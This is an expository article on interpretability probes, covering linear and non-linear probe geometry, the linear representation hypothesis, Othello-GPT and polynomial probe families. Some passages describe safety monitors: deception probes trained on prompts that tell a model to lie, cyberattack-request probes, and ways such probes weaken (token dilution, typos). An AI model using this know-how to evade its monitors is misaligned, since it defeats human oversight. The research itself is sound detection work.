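# How a probe's assumed geometry shapes what interpretability finds

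## What a probe is and what it assumes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the numbers a larger neural network computes while processing it. If a simple probe can predict whether a sentence is in French, or whether a chatbot's answer is a lie, researchers usually conclude that the network represents that property somewhere inside. Probing is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute internally. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the best-known version for image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Probes are now also used for safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the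 probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

A probe assumes something about the shape of what it measures, just as a thermometer assumes, correctly, that temperature is a single number. Most probes assume a straight line, and whether that is correct for a given concept in a given network is an empirical question.

### Activations and the residual stream

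A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the next steps as a running sum. Each layer adds two vectors to the total at every token position. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

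An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt yields 1,600 activations, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at an innocuous word late in a conversation can depend on an instruction to lie at the start.

### Training a linear probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a method typical of current practice. To create labelled inputs for their deception probe, they first put each of 306 true facts into two short conversations. The conversations are identical except that the opening instruction describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The assistant's reply stops five words before the end of the fact, so the model could still finish it honestly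 or deceptively.

They then ran the conversations through Llama-3.1-8B. They stored activations only from the unfinished reply, because the opening instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and a probe with access to that instruction could score perfectly by detecting the word. They held out a fifth of the facts for a later test. The language model stays frozen, and only the probe is trained.

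A linear probe gives each activation h a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with the same number of entries as h, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe measures how far h extends along w, which is called the probe's direction. Two activations get the same score if the difference between them is perpendicular to w, however far apart they are.

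There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible, where y is 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones. Practitioners usually add a penalty on the length of w, to discourage it from relying on small accidental differences. The other method, difference in means, involves no fitting at all. It subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other:

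w = μ₊ − μ₋

With matched pairs, whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction.

Difference in means and logistic regression can give quite different directions from the same data. Suppose the classes differ by one unit along each of two axes, but the activations scatter three times as widely along the second. The difference in means weights both axes equally. If the scatter is bell-shaped and the data plentiful, logistic regression puts about nine times as much weight on the first axis, where the classes overlap less.

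Bajwa and Poesio grade the result using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. They prefer it to accuracy because accuracy requires a cut-off score, and cut-offs are not comparable between methods or datasets. However, a probe can have an AUROC near 1.0 on new data while every example, honest or deceptive, scores above the old cut-off. Such a probe would be useless as an alarm until somebody recalibrated it.

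A good AUROC on the held-out fifth is also weak evidence that the probe has found deception, because those examples share the training set's quirks. A harder test is transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on transfer tests, including two on deception. One uses 54 examples whose honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer word for word and differ only in background. The other uses 742 role-playing examples in which the answer differs.

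### Steering and ablation

Even if a probe transfers perfectly, the network may not use the information the probe finds. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a vector v to the activations while the model runs, h ← h + αv, and check whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, they set each activation's component along a unit vector u to zero, h ← h − (u·h)u.

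Bajwa and Poesio found that the direction that detects a behaviour best can differ from the one that steers it best. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and difference in means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), apparently in part because of the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

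Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that probe weights and differences in means are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If one axis of activation space is stretched tenfold, a difference in means grows tenfold along that axis, while a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to a tenth to give the same scores. Researchers routinely compare the angle between two such vectors, which assumes a particular way of measuring length and angle. A description such as "the deception direction" is therefore incomplete without the method that produced it.

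### What the analyst decides before seeing data

A probe family is the set of functions from which training picks a probe, such as all linear functions or all quadratic ones. Its inductive bias is the preference it builds in before training. The linear family is strongly biased because the score must rise steadily in one direction. If a feature's values lie in order along a straight line, a middle value can never score higher than both extremes. Quadratic functions can enclose a region, and small neural networks can fit almost any boundary, so they are also more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

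Where to look is an assumption too. Kramár and colleagues take activations from one fixed layer near the middle of the model; Bajwa and Poesio choose the layer by its AUROC. Then there is the matter of tokens. A conversation has many activations and needs one score, so the analyst must either pick a position, often the last, or pool several. The simplest pooling averages the scores of all n tokens:

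score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

Averaging over tokens treats evidence as spread evenly through the text. If ten tokens of a 10,000-token prompt ask for malware, they contribute a thousandth of the weight in the average. Kramár and colleagues built probes that take the highest-scoring token instead, which assumes that a single token can be enough. In attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio excluded formatting markers after finding that these tokens, which were the same in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples and diluted the signal.

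*Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, shows that a probe can be sensitive to the choice of token position. An ordinary typo rotates the activation sharply at the affected token, and the disturbance fades over the tokens that follow. Pooling over several positions reduced the performance loss caused by a local error to half a percentage point or less, but when errors were spread through the text, even the better pooling methods lost about 3.8 points.

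### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input, such as its language or sentiment. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated the hypothesis in its modern form and argued for it. A neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer stored that feature as a direction, while any other format would take more steps.

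*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that some or many features are directions, from a strong claim, that all or the vast majority are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak claim well supported and the strong claim speculative, and noted that finding more examples of linear features does little to support the strong claim. That seems right, because the examples come from people who searched with linear tools. Yet some safety proposals, such as listing every feature in a model and checking each for danger, need something close to the strong claim.

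The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, said in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the earlier definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add when they occur together and scale with intensity. A feature that needs two dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, can still behave linearly in this sense.

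Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three further readings in the literature:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words, "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

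They proved that the three readings are connected, given a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles). Training does not determine the inner product, because one can transform a model's internal vectors and its output-word vectors together in a way that changes the angles but leaves every output probability the same. An ordinary probe also does not necessarily find the line in the subspace reading. For example, if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men, a probe for French will partly detect maleness.

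### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one fully active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows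 exponentially with the dimension.

Interference between features can make a linear probe inaccurate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly. If feature j has strength zⱼ and direction aⱼ, a probe vector bᵢ for feature i returns Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), so it picks up every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to bᵢ. To recover all features accurately whenever at most k are active, a non-linear decoder needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, while linear probes need roughly k², ignoring logarithmic factors. A layer could therefore store features linearly, as the hypothesis requires, and some linear probes could still fail to read them accurately.

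### A hypothesis more often used than tested

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. It sorted a selection of them by the role the hypothesis plays. The largest group, nearly forty papers, assumed the hypothesis to justify a method such as linear probing or steering. Eleven offered supporting examples, six offered counterexamples, and two ran statistical tests. A method can work well without its justification, so this does not invalidate the papers in the largest group, but a researcher who cites the hypothesis as established is often citing other researchers' working assumption.

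The survey objects more seriously that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linearity should specify a model, a layer, a feature definition and a dataset, and should count as true only if some linear map predicts the feature in that setting within a stated error. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which must be tested by intervention. Much of the support borrowed from other work does not meet this standard. For instance, the proofs of Park and colleagues concern the final layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

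How a feature is defined can by itself determine what a probe finds. The survey gives the example of a small model that other researchers had trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. Relabelling the same squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, raised accuracy to 99%. The players alternate, so "black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and no single direction tracks colour.

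A probe can miss a concept that is there or report one that is not. The first Othello result missed a concept because the probe was trained on the wrong label. A probe family with the wrong shape can cause the same error, and so can training data that leave out the cases where the concept appears. A probe can report an absent concept if it has too much capacity, or if its training data are unrepresentative and something else varies along with the label. Alain and Bengio warned of the extreme case in 2016: very large models can fit even random labels, and a probe that did so would give meaningless readings.

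## What a linear probe reports when a feature is not a straight line

If a feature does not lie along a straight line, a linear probe for it may fail, get a middling score, or score so well that nobody checks the feature's shape. The outcome depends on what the analyst trains the probe to predict. The simplest cases can be worked out by hand.

### A week on a circle

Suppose a network represents the day of the week with two numbers that place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. (Lee and colleagues list studies that found weekday circles in real language models.) Monday is day 0, and day k sits at an angle of 2πk/7, or k × 51.4 degrees. The last column of the table gives the day number the best linear probe predicts.

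| Day | k | cos | sin | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.00 |

A linear probe for "is it Monday?" works perfectly. Projected onto Monday's own direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so any cut-off between 0.62 and 1 will do. A probe for the weekend works too, as does one for any run of adjacent days, because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs. Monday, Wednesday and Friday do not form an arc. The best line for that group classifies five of the seven days correctly, one more than a probe that always answers "no". (In a real model the days also differ along other dimensions,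 which may let a linear probe separate this group for reasons unrelated to the circle.)

Now suppose the analyst trains a probe to predict the day number k from the two coordinates, by ordinary linear regression:

predicted k = 3 + a cos θ + b sin θ

The 3 is the average day number. With evenly spaced points, the cosines sum to zero, and so do the sines and the products of the two, while the squares of each sum to 7/2. The best coefficients are therefore

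a = (2/7) Σ k cos θₖ = (2/7)(−3.50) = −1.00

b = (2/7) Σ k sin θₖ = (2/7)(−7.27) = −2.08

The squared differences between the day numbers and their average add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. The probe explains (7/2)(a² + b²) = 18.6 of that total, so its R-squared (the share of variation explained) is 0.66.

There is no noise in this example, and the activations determine the day completely. Most of the error comes from Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. The probe predicts 4 for Sunday and 2 for Monday instead of 6 and 0. If the analyst starts the week on Sunday instead, R-squared stays at 0.66 but the best direction turns by 51 degrees, so a "day direction" reported for the network would partly reflect a calendar convention.

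A linear probe with two outputs can recover the exact day. One output returns the cosine and the other the sine, and together they give the angle. A seven-way linear classifier also gets every day right, since it can score each day by projecting onto that day's direction, and the correct day always scores highest. A readout along a single axis therefore fails on the circle, but other linear maps work. The classifier's perfect accuracy is not evidence that the days form a circle, because seven unrelated directions, one for each day, would produce the same result.

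### Exclusive or

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a network stores feature a along one axis and feature b along another, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The inputs then fall on the corners of a square. XOR is true at the diagonally opposite corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

No line separates the two diagonals. A linear probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c, so its scores at the two true corners add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its scores at the two false corners. If both true corners scored above zero and both false ones below, the first sum would be positive and the second negative, but the sums are equal.

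If a feature is the XOR of two binary features, a and b, and the four combinations of their values are equally common, a linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever direction it uses. Its accuracy can still reach 75%, because a probe for "a or b" classifies three of the four combinations correctly. A researcher who reports only accuracy might mistake this for a weak signal. A quadratic probe can classify all four correctly, because XOR equals a + b − 2ab and a quadratic probe can include the product ab.

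However, the network may already have computed the XOR in an earlier layer and stored the result along a third axis, where a linear probe could read it. A linear probe for XOR therefore tests whether the network has computed it, while a non-linear probe can succeed even if the network hasn't, because the probe can compute the XOR itself.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network, discusses an observation by the researcher Samuel Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in language models. A probe trained to detect a on data where b is always false could learn "a XOR b" instead, because the two are identical on those data but give opposite answers once b is true. In the toy network, reading the XOR required a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading the plain feature did. The usual penalty on long weight vectors would therefore steer a probe towards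 the plain feature, which may help explain why probes often generalise better than this ambiguity would suggest.

### A feature stored as a distance from zero

A network can also use one direction for two features, by giving one of them the sign of the projection and the other its size. Imagine four kinds of text with these projections onto a "food" direction:

- no food, no country: −2
- no food, a country: −0.5
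- food and a country: 0.5
- food, no country: 2

The projection separates food texts from non-food texts perfectly. Its AUROC for "mentions a country" is 0.5, because the country texts are in the middle and the others are at both ends. The squared projection is 0.25 for every country text and 4 for every other text, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* contains a trained network that works much like this. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a small classifier to detect eight features of short texts and challenged people to find the one that a particular layer does not represent as a direction. That layer's activation has 64 numbers. For seven of the features, a linear probe and a small neural network both have an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987.

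That gap shows that the information is present, but not what form it takes. Country does not appear to be a simple combination of two other features, since none of the 63 combinations of the other seven (XOR, AND and OR for every pair) matched the country label on more than 51.2% of texts. The country texts do not form a single cluster either, since assigning each text to the nearer class average gives 49.5% accuracy. They do tend to have shorter activation vectors, and length alone predicts the country label with an AUROC of 0.79.

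A quadratic probe comes much closer, with an AUROC of 0.973, and its weights reveal the form. Such a probe computes

score = hᵀAh + w·h + b

where the matrix A holds the weights on products of coordinates. Any symmetric A splits into perpendicular axes, each with one weight on the squared projection along it. In the trained probe one axis had a weight of −8.47, more than three times the size of any other. The negative sign means that the score falls as the projection moves away from zero in either direction. This axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's food direction, where 1 would mean that they coincide. The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicts country with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and country are statistically independent in the data, so the network is not exploiting a correlation between them.

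A single axis is still a simplification. A non-linear probe that compresses the activation into one learned dimension predicts country with 94.7% accuracy, and one that uses two dimensions reaches 97.3%. In two dimensions, the country texts lie in the middle of a disc with the other texts around them, and the angle encodes food and sentiment. The network uses the distance from the centre. Moving activations inwards for texts without a country changed the network's country answer 82% of the time, and moving them outwards for country texts changed it 99% of the time, with hardly any effect on the other seven answers.

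A linear probe can also read country perfectly one operation earlier, just before the layer replaces negative values with zero. Almost all of the linear signal for country is in 53 neurons whose values are negative, and so become zero, for nearly every text. An analyst who took activations at that earlier point would have called the feature linear.

BlueDot deliberately built an exception, so its puzzle shows that magnitude coding is possible but not how common it is. Networks sometimes learn it without being designed to. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, to memorise and repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks distinguished positions in the list by magnitude, in layers that the researchers compare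 to an onion, and any single direction cuts through several layers at once. Larger networks gave each position its own linear subspace. This suggests that a shortage of dimensions encourages magnitude coding, though language models have a different architecture and far more dimensions.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong label

Disc colour in the Othello model mentioned earlier is the best-known apparent case of a non-linear feature, but it turned out to be an XOR. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random Othello games. It saw only the names of the squares played and learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To do this it apparently had to keep track of the board, which is complicated because a disc changes colour whenever the opponent traps it between two discs.

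Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained copy, so they were not simply computing the board from any scrambled record of the moves. Li and colleagues then edited activations until the non-linear probe reported a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit the new board. They reasonably concluded from this evidence that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

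Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to play was almost perfect on those positions, and it worked reasonably well with white to play when its output was flipped. This suggested that the model represents pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

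Disc colour follows the same algebra as the XOR square. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1, so a linear probe that can recover both m and t still cannot recover colour. Nanda suggests that the non-linear probe extracted m and t separately and combined them itself.

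Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained the near-perfect linear probes for the new labels and also used the probes' directions to steer the model. In a test of flipping one disc, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of 2.72 errors with no intervention, 0.12 with the earlier non-linear editing method, and 0.10 when they only added a vector.

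The earlier linear probes' accuracy of about 75% did not reflect even partial knowledge of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a decoder that uses only where the players placed their discs, without accounting for later flips. That decoder scores 76.2% on black, white and empty, slightly more than the 74.5% of a linear probe on the network's activations. On "mine" and "theirs", the decoder scores 80.3% and the linear probe 98.6%.

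Othello-GPT became evidence for the linear representation hypothesis partly because the outcome was in doubt. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both the original study and the later one, had expected a non-linear representation. Later work found little sign of a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and retrained the probe, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. The retrained probe was also linear, so the test could not have found a copy stored non-linearly. Using 64 separate linear probes, one for each square, also misses some of the geometry. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats square and colour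 as distinct concepts and finds structure that the separate directions share.

### Reading a gap between linear and non-linear probes

If a non-linear probe beats a well-trained linear one on new data, the activations contain information about the label that the linear probe cannot use. This happened in both the country puzzle and Othello-GPT, but for different reasons. The country feature itself had a curved shape, whereas in Othello-GPT the non-linear probe combined two simpler features to predict the researchers' label.

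Fixing a second variable can expose the structure. Nanda's probe worked once the training data included only one player's turns. But the same approach would work on the four illustrative food values. Among texts that mention food, a low projection means a country, and among the rest a high projection does. Splitting the data therefore shows that the sign flips, but not which variable the network uses. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence of that. Adding the "mine" direction changes Othello-GPT's moves correctly, and moving an activation towards the centre of the disc changes the puzzle network's answer about countries.

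Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on how we describe the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since gravity depends on squared distance, the second description may be closer to what the model computes.

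When a non-linear probe outperforms a linear readout, the conclusion also depends on which linear readout was used. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compares a small neural network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the neural network reached 100% accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while the logit lens reached at most 28%. Billa interprets a large gap of this kind as non-linear encoding. But the logit lens is one fixed linear map, and the country could be encoded along a straight direction that this map does not pick out. Distinguishing these two cases would require a linear probe trained on the same prompts. Logit-lens accuracy did, however, predict well which concepts Billa could steer.

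A linear probe can be as accurate as a neural network even when the feature is not a straight line. On the weekday circle, a seven-way linear classifier already separates the days perfectly, so a neural network could not improve on it. To find the circle, an analyst would have to look at how the seven days are arranged.

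## Probes that assume other shapes, and how to choose among them

An analyst who suspects that a model does not represent a concept along a straight line can choose a probe family that assumes another shape. More flexible families can detect more shapes, but most have many more parameters to learn from the same labelled examples. The table lists the number of parameters for activations with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

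| Probe | Output for activation h | What it assumes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·h + b | The score rises along one direction | 4,097 |
| Subspace, two outputs | w₁·h + b₁ and w₂·h + b₂ | The values have known coordinates in a flat plane | 8,194 |
| Quadratic, one product | (u·h + c)(v·h + e) + w·h + b | Two directions interact | 12,291 |
| Linear field, nine values | One linear score per value | Each value has a direction, and similar values have similar directions | 36,873 |
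| Neural network, 64 hidden units | Weighted sum of 64 projections, with negative ones set to zero | Very little | 262,273 |
| Degree-five polynomial, 64 components per degree | Weighted sum of powers of projections | A limited number of directions matter | 1,052,929 |
| Full quadratic | hᵀAh + w·h + b | Any two coordinates may interact | 8,394,753 |

A full cubic probe would have about 11.5 billion parameters, more than Llama-3.1-8B. Structural and hyperbolic probes, which suit grammar and hierarchies, assume that distances between activations reflect distances in a tree.

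### Several linear outputs

A subspace probe has k linear outputs instead of one, so it reads a flat subspace of up to k dimensions. The analyst supplies target coordinates in that subspace, such as the cosine and sine that recovered the exact day on the weekday circle. The probe has only k times as many parameters as a linear probe.

The weakness is that the analyst has to know the coordinates in advance. Each output is also still linear. Two outputs can return features a and b separately, but if the label is their XOR, computing it takes a further nonlinear step outside the probe.

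### Linear field probing

A seven-way classifier can identify the day of the week perfectly whether the days lie on a circle or along seven unrelated directions, but its weights differ between the two cases. If the days lie on a circle, the weight vectors of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, those of days two apart −0.22, and those of days three apart −0.90. If the days lie along seven perpendicular directions at equal length, and the classifier is trained with the usual penalty on large weights, every pair of weight vectors has a cosine similarity of −1/6.

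Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, developed this idea into linear field probing. The method gives each possible value z of a variable its own probe vector Ψ(z), and scores how well an activation h matches that value by h·Ψ(z). They proved that the arrangement of these vectors determines which functions of z are linearly readable. If the vectors form a circle in a plane, for instance, the readable functions are weighted sums of cos θ and sin θ. The day number is not such a sum, so the linear regression on the weekday circle explained only 66% of the variation in day number.

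In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They then trained a nine-way linear classifier at each layer to identify the distribution's mean, which ranged from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last.

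The probe vectors changed smoothly with the mean, so Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. This would not work for a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, because those classes have no intermediate values. However, a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, so no single direction tracked the mean over the whole range.

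Sarfati and colleagues warn that probe vectors describe how to read a value, not how the network stores it. Like logistic regression, a probe puts less weight on directions where the classes overlap, so its vectors need not resemble the activations. In their model, a few directions dominated the readout even though the activations lay on a strongly curved path. The method also needs enough examples of every value, and the analyst has to guess which variable the network tracks.

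### Why polynomials

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right probe families from first principles. They imagine two language models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input. Because the models behave identically, a property readable inside one should be readable inside the other with the same kind of probe.

How much can the activations of two such models differ? Let h(x) be the first model's final activation on input x, and Λ the matrix that converts it into token scores. Mark the second model's versions with a star. Since the scores agree,

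Λ*h*(x) = Λh(x) for every x

Assume that the activations span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, meaning that no dimension is wasted. Then some matrix L undoes Λ*, so that LΛ* is the identity. Multiplying both sides by L gives

h*(x) = LΛh(x)

The second model's final activations are therefore a fixed matrix times the first model's, and the same argument in reverse shows that the matrix is invertible. If the output layer also has bias terms, the activations can shift by a constant vector, because the biases can cancel the shift. The two sets of activations are then related by an affine map:

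h* = Mh + t

Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation.

They conclude that a probe family should be stable under affine maps. If two models' activations differ only by an affine map and the family contains a probe for the first model, it should also contain one that gives the same scores on the second. Otherwise a property could look readable in one model and unreadable in another that behaves identically. The linear family meets this condition, because w·h + b is still linear after any affine map. A family that allows products of two different neurons but no squares does not meet it, because rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees turns h₁h₂ into (p² − q²)/2, where p and q are the new coordinates, and this expression contains squares.

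Lee and Kondor's other requirement is simplicity: the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space, so that every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. They prove that the only families of continuous functions meeting both requirements, apart from the trivial one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2. If a probe has several outputs, each must be a polynomial of bounded degree.

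The one-dimensional case shows why. Stretching and shifting x² gives

(ax + b)² = a²x² + 2abx + b²

which is a weighted sum of x², x and 1. Stretching eˣ gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on without end, and no finite list of functions covers them all. The same happens when we shift max(0, x), the function inside most small neural networks, because each shift puts the kink in a new place.

This is a good argument against families tied to particular neurons, but a weaker one against neural networks. A network probe with 64 hidden units and biases is also stable under affine maps, because its first layer can absorb M and t. It fails only the simplicity requirement, because the sum of two such networks generally needs 128 hidden units. The low-rank quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor recommend fail it in the same way, so the choice between the two has to depend on how they perform and how easily they overfit.

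Even for linear probes, the theorem covers only the family of possible probes, not how one is trained. The usual penalty on the length of the weight vector w depends on the coordinates, so two analysts who scale the axes differently can get probes that rank the same inputs differently.

The biggest gap is that Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer, while many probes, including Google DeepMind's, read a middle one. Activations in a middle layer go through further non-linear steps. If the next step sets each neuron's negative values to zero, rotating the activations would change what the network computes. Individual neurons then have a special status, and a probe that selects a few of them could be reasonable. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

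Lee and Kondor also use the theory to move linear probes between models. Directions perpendicular to all of the probes' weight vectors don't affect the scores, so the method discards those directions and aligns the remaining ones using unlabelled texts given to both models. They moved probes from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for the second model. The transferred probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) to 0.97 for sentiment.

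In another test, they used eight probes for other concepts to transfer a privacy-violation probe to Mistral. The transferred probe scored 0.68, compared with 0.93 when they aligned the full activations. They consider the drop useful because it indicates that the eight probes do not cover the concept. Someone who only needed a privacy detector would prefer the full alignment.

### Low-rank quadratic probes

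A full quadratic probe has millions of parameters, and a typical labelled dataset has thousands of examples. A low-rank quadratic probe allows only R products of linear readings:

score = Σᵣ (uᵣ·h + cᵣ)(vᵣ·h + eᵣ) + w·h + b

One product of projections onto u and v is enough for XOR, and therefore for disc colour in Othello-GPT. If u and v lie along the same line, the product becomes a squared projection, which the probe needed to detect the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle. Applying an affine map to the activations doesn't change the number of products needed.

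Some shapes need a higher-degree probe. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around a circle, so this pattern requires degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points, and probes one degree lower did no better than chance. By the same rule, a probe must be cubic to pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday on the weekday circle, because the answer changes six times around the circle.

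Lee and Kondor tested real language models on subject–verb agreement. "The dogs run" agrees in number and "the dogs runs" does not. Two words agree when both are singular or both are plural, which is the opposite of XOR and has the same geometry. Lee and Kondor used three small models from the open Pythia family. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to the subject and to the verb, and combined the resulting 60 scores in different ways. On the largest model, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872, and a quadratic with one product 0.955. The quadratic with one product beat the linear combination by 16.8, 19.0 and 20.0 points on the three models, from smallest to largest.

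The full quadratic did worse than the single product because it overfitted. It had 1,891 parameters, about ten times as many as the single product, and its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995 on every model. Fitting interactions directly to the raw activations of the two words did even worse, scoring 20 to 32 points below the single product.

The size of the gain says little about how often language models need quadratic probes. Lee and Kondor chose a task that has a product in it by construction. They also took the subject and the verb from different sentences, to stop the probe from recognising sentences, so the language model had never compared the two words. The probe did the comparing. (The linear results of 0.73 to 0.76, rather than 0.5, presumably reflect an uneven mix of the four combinations.)

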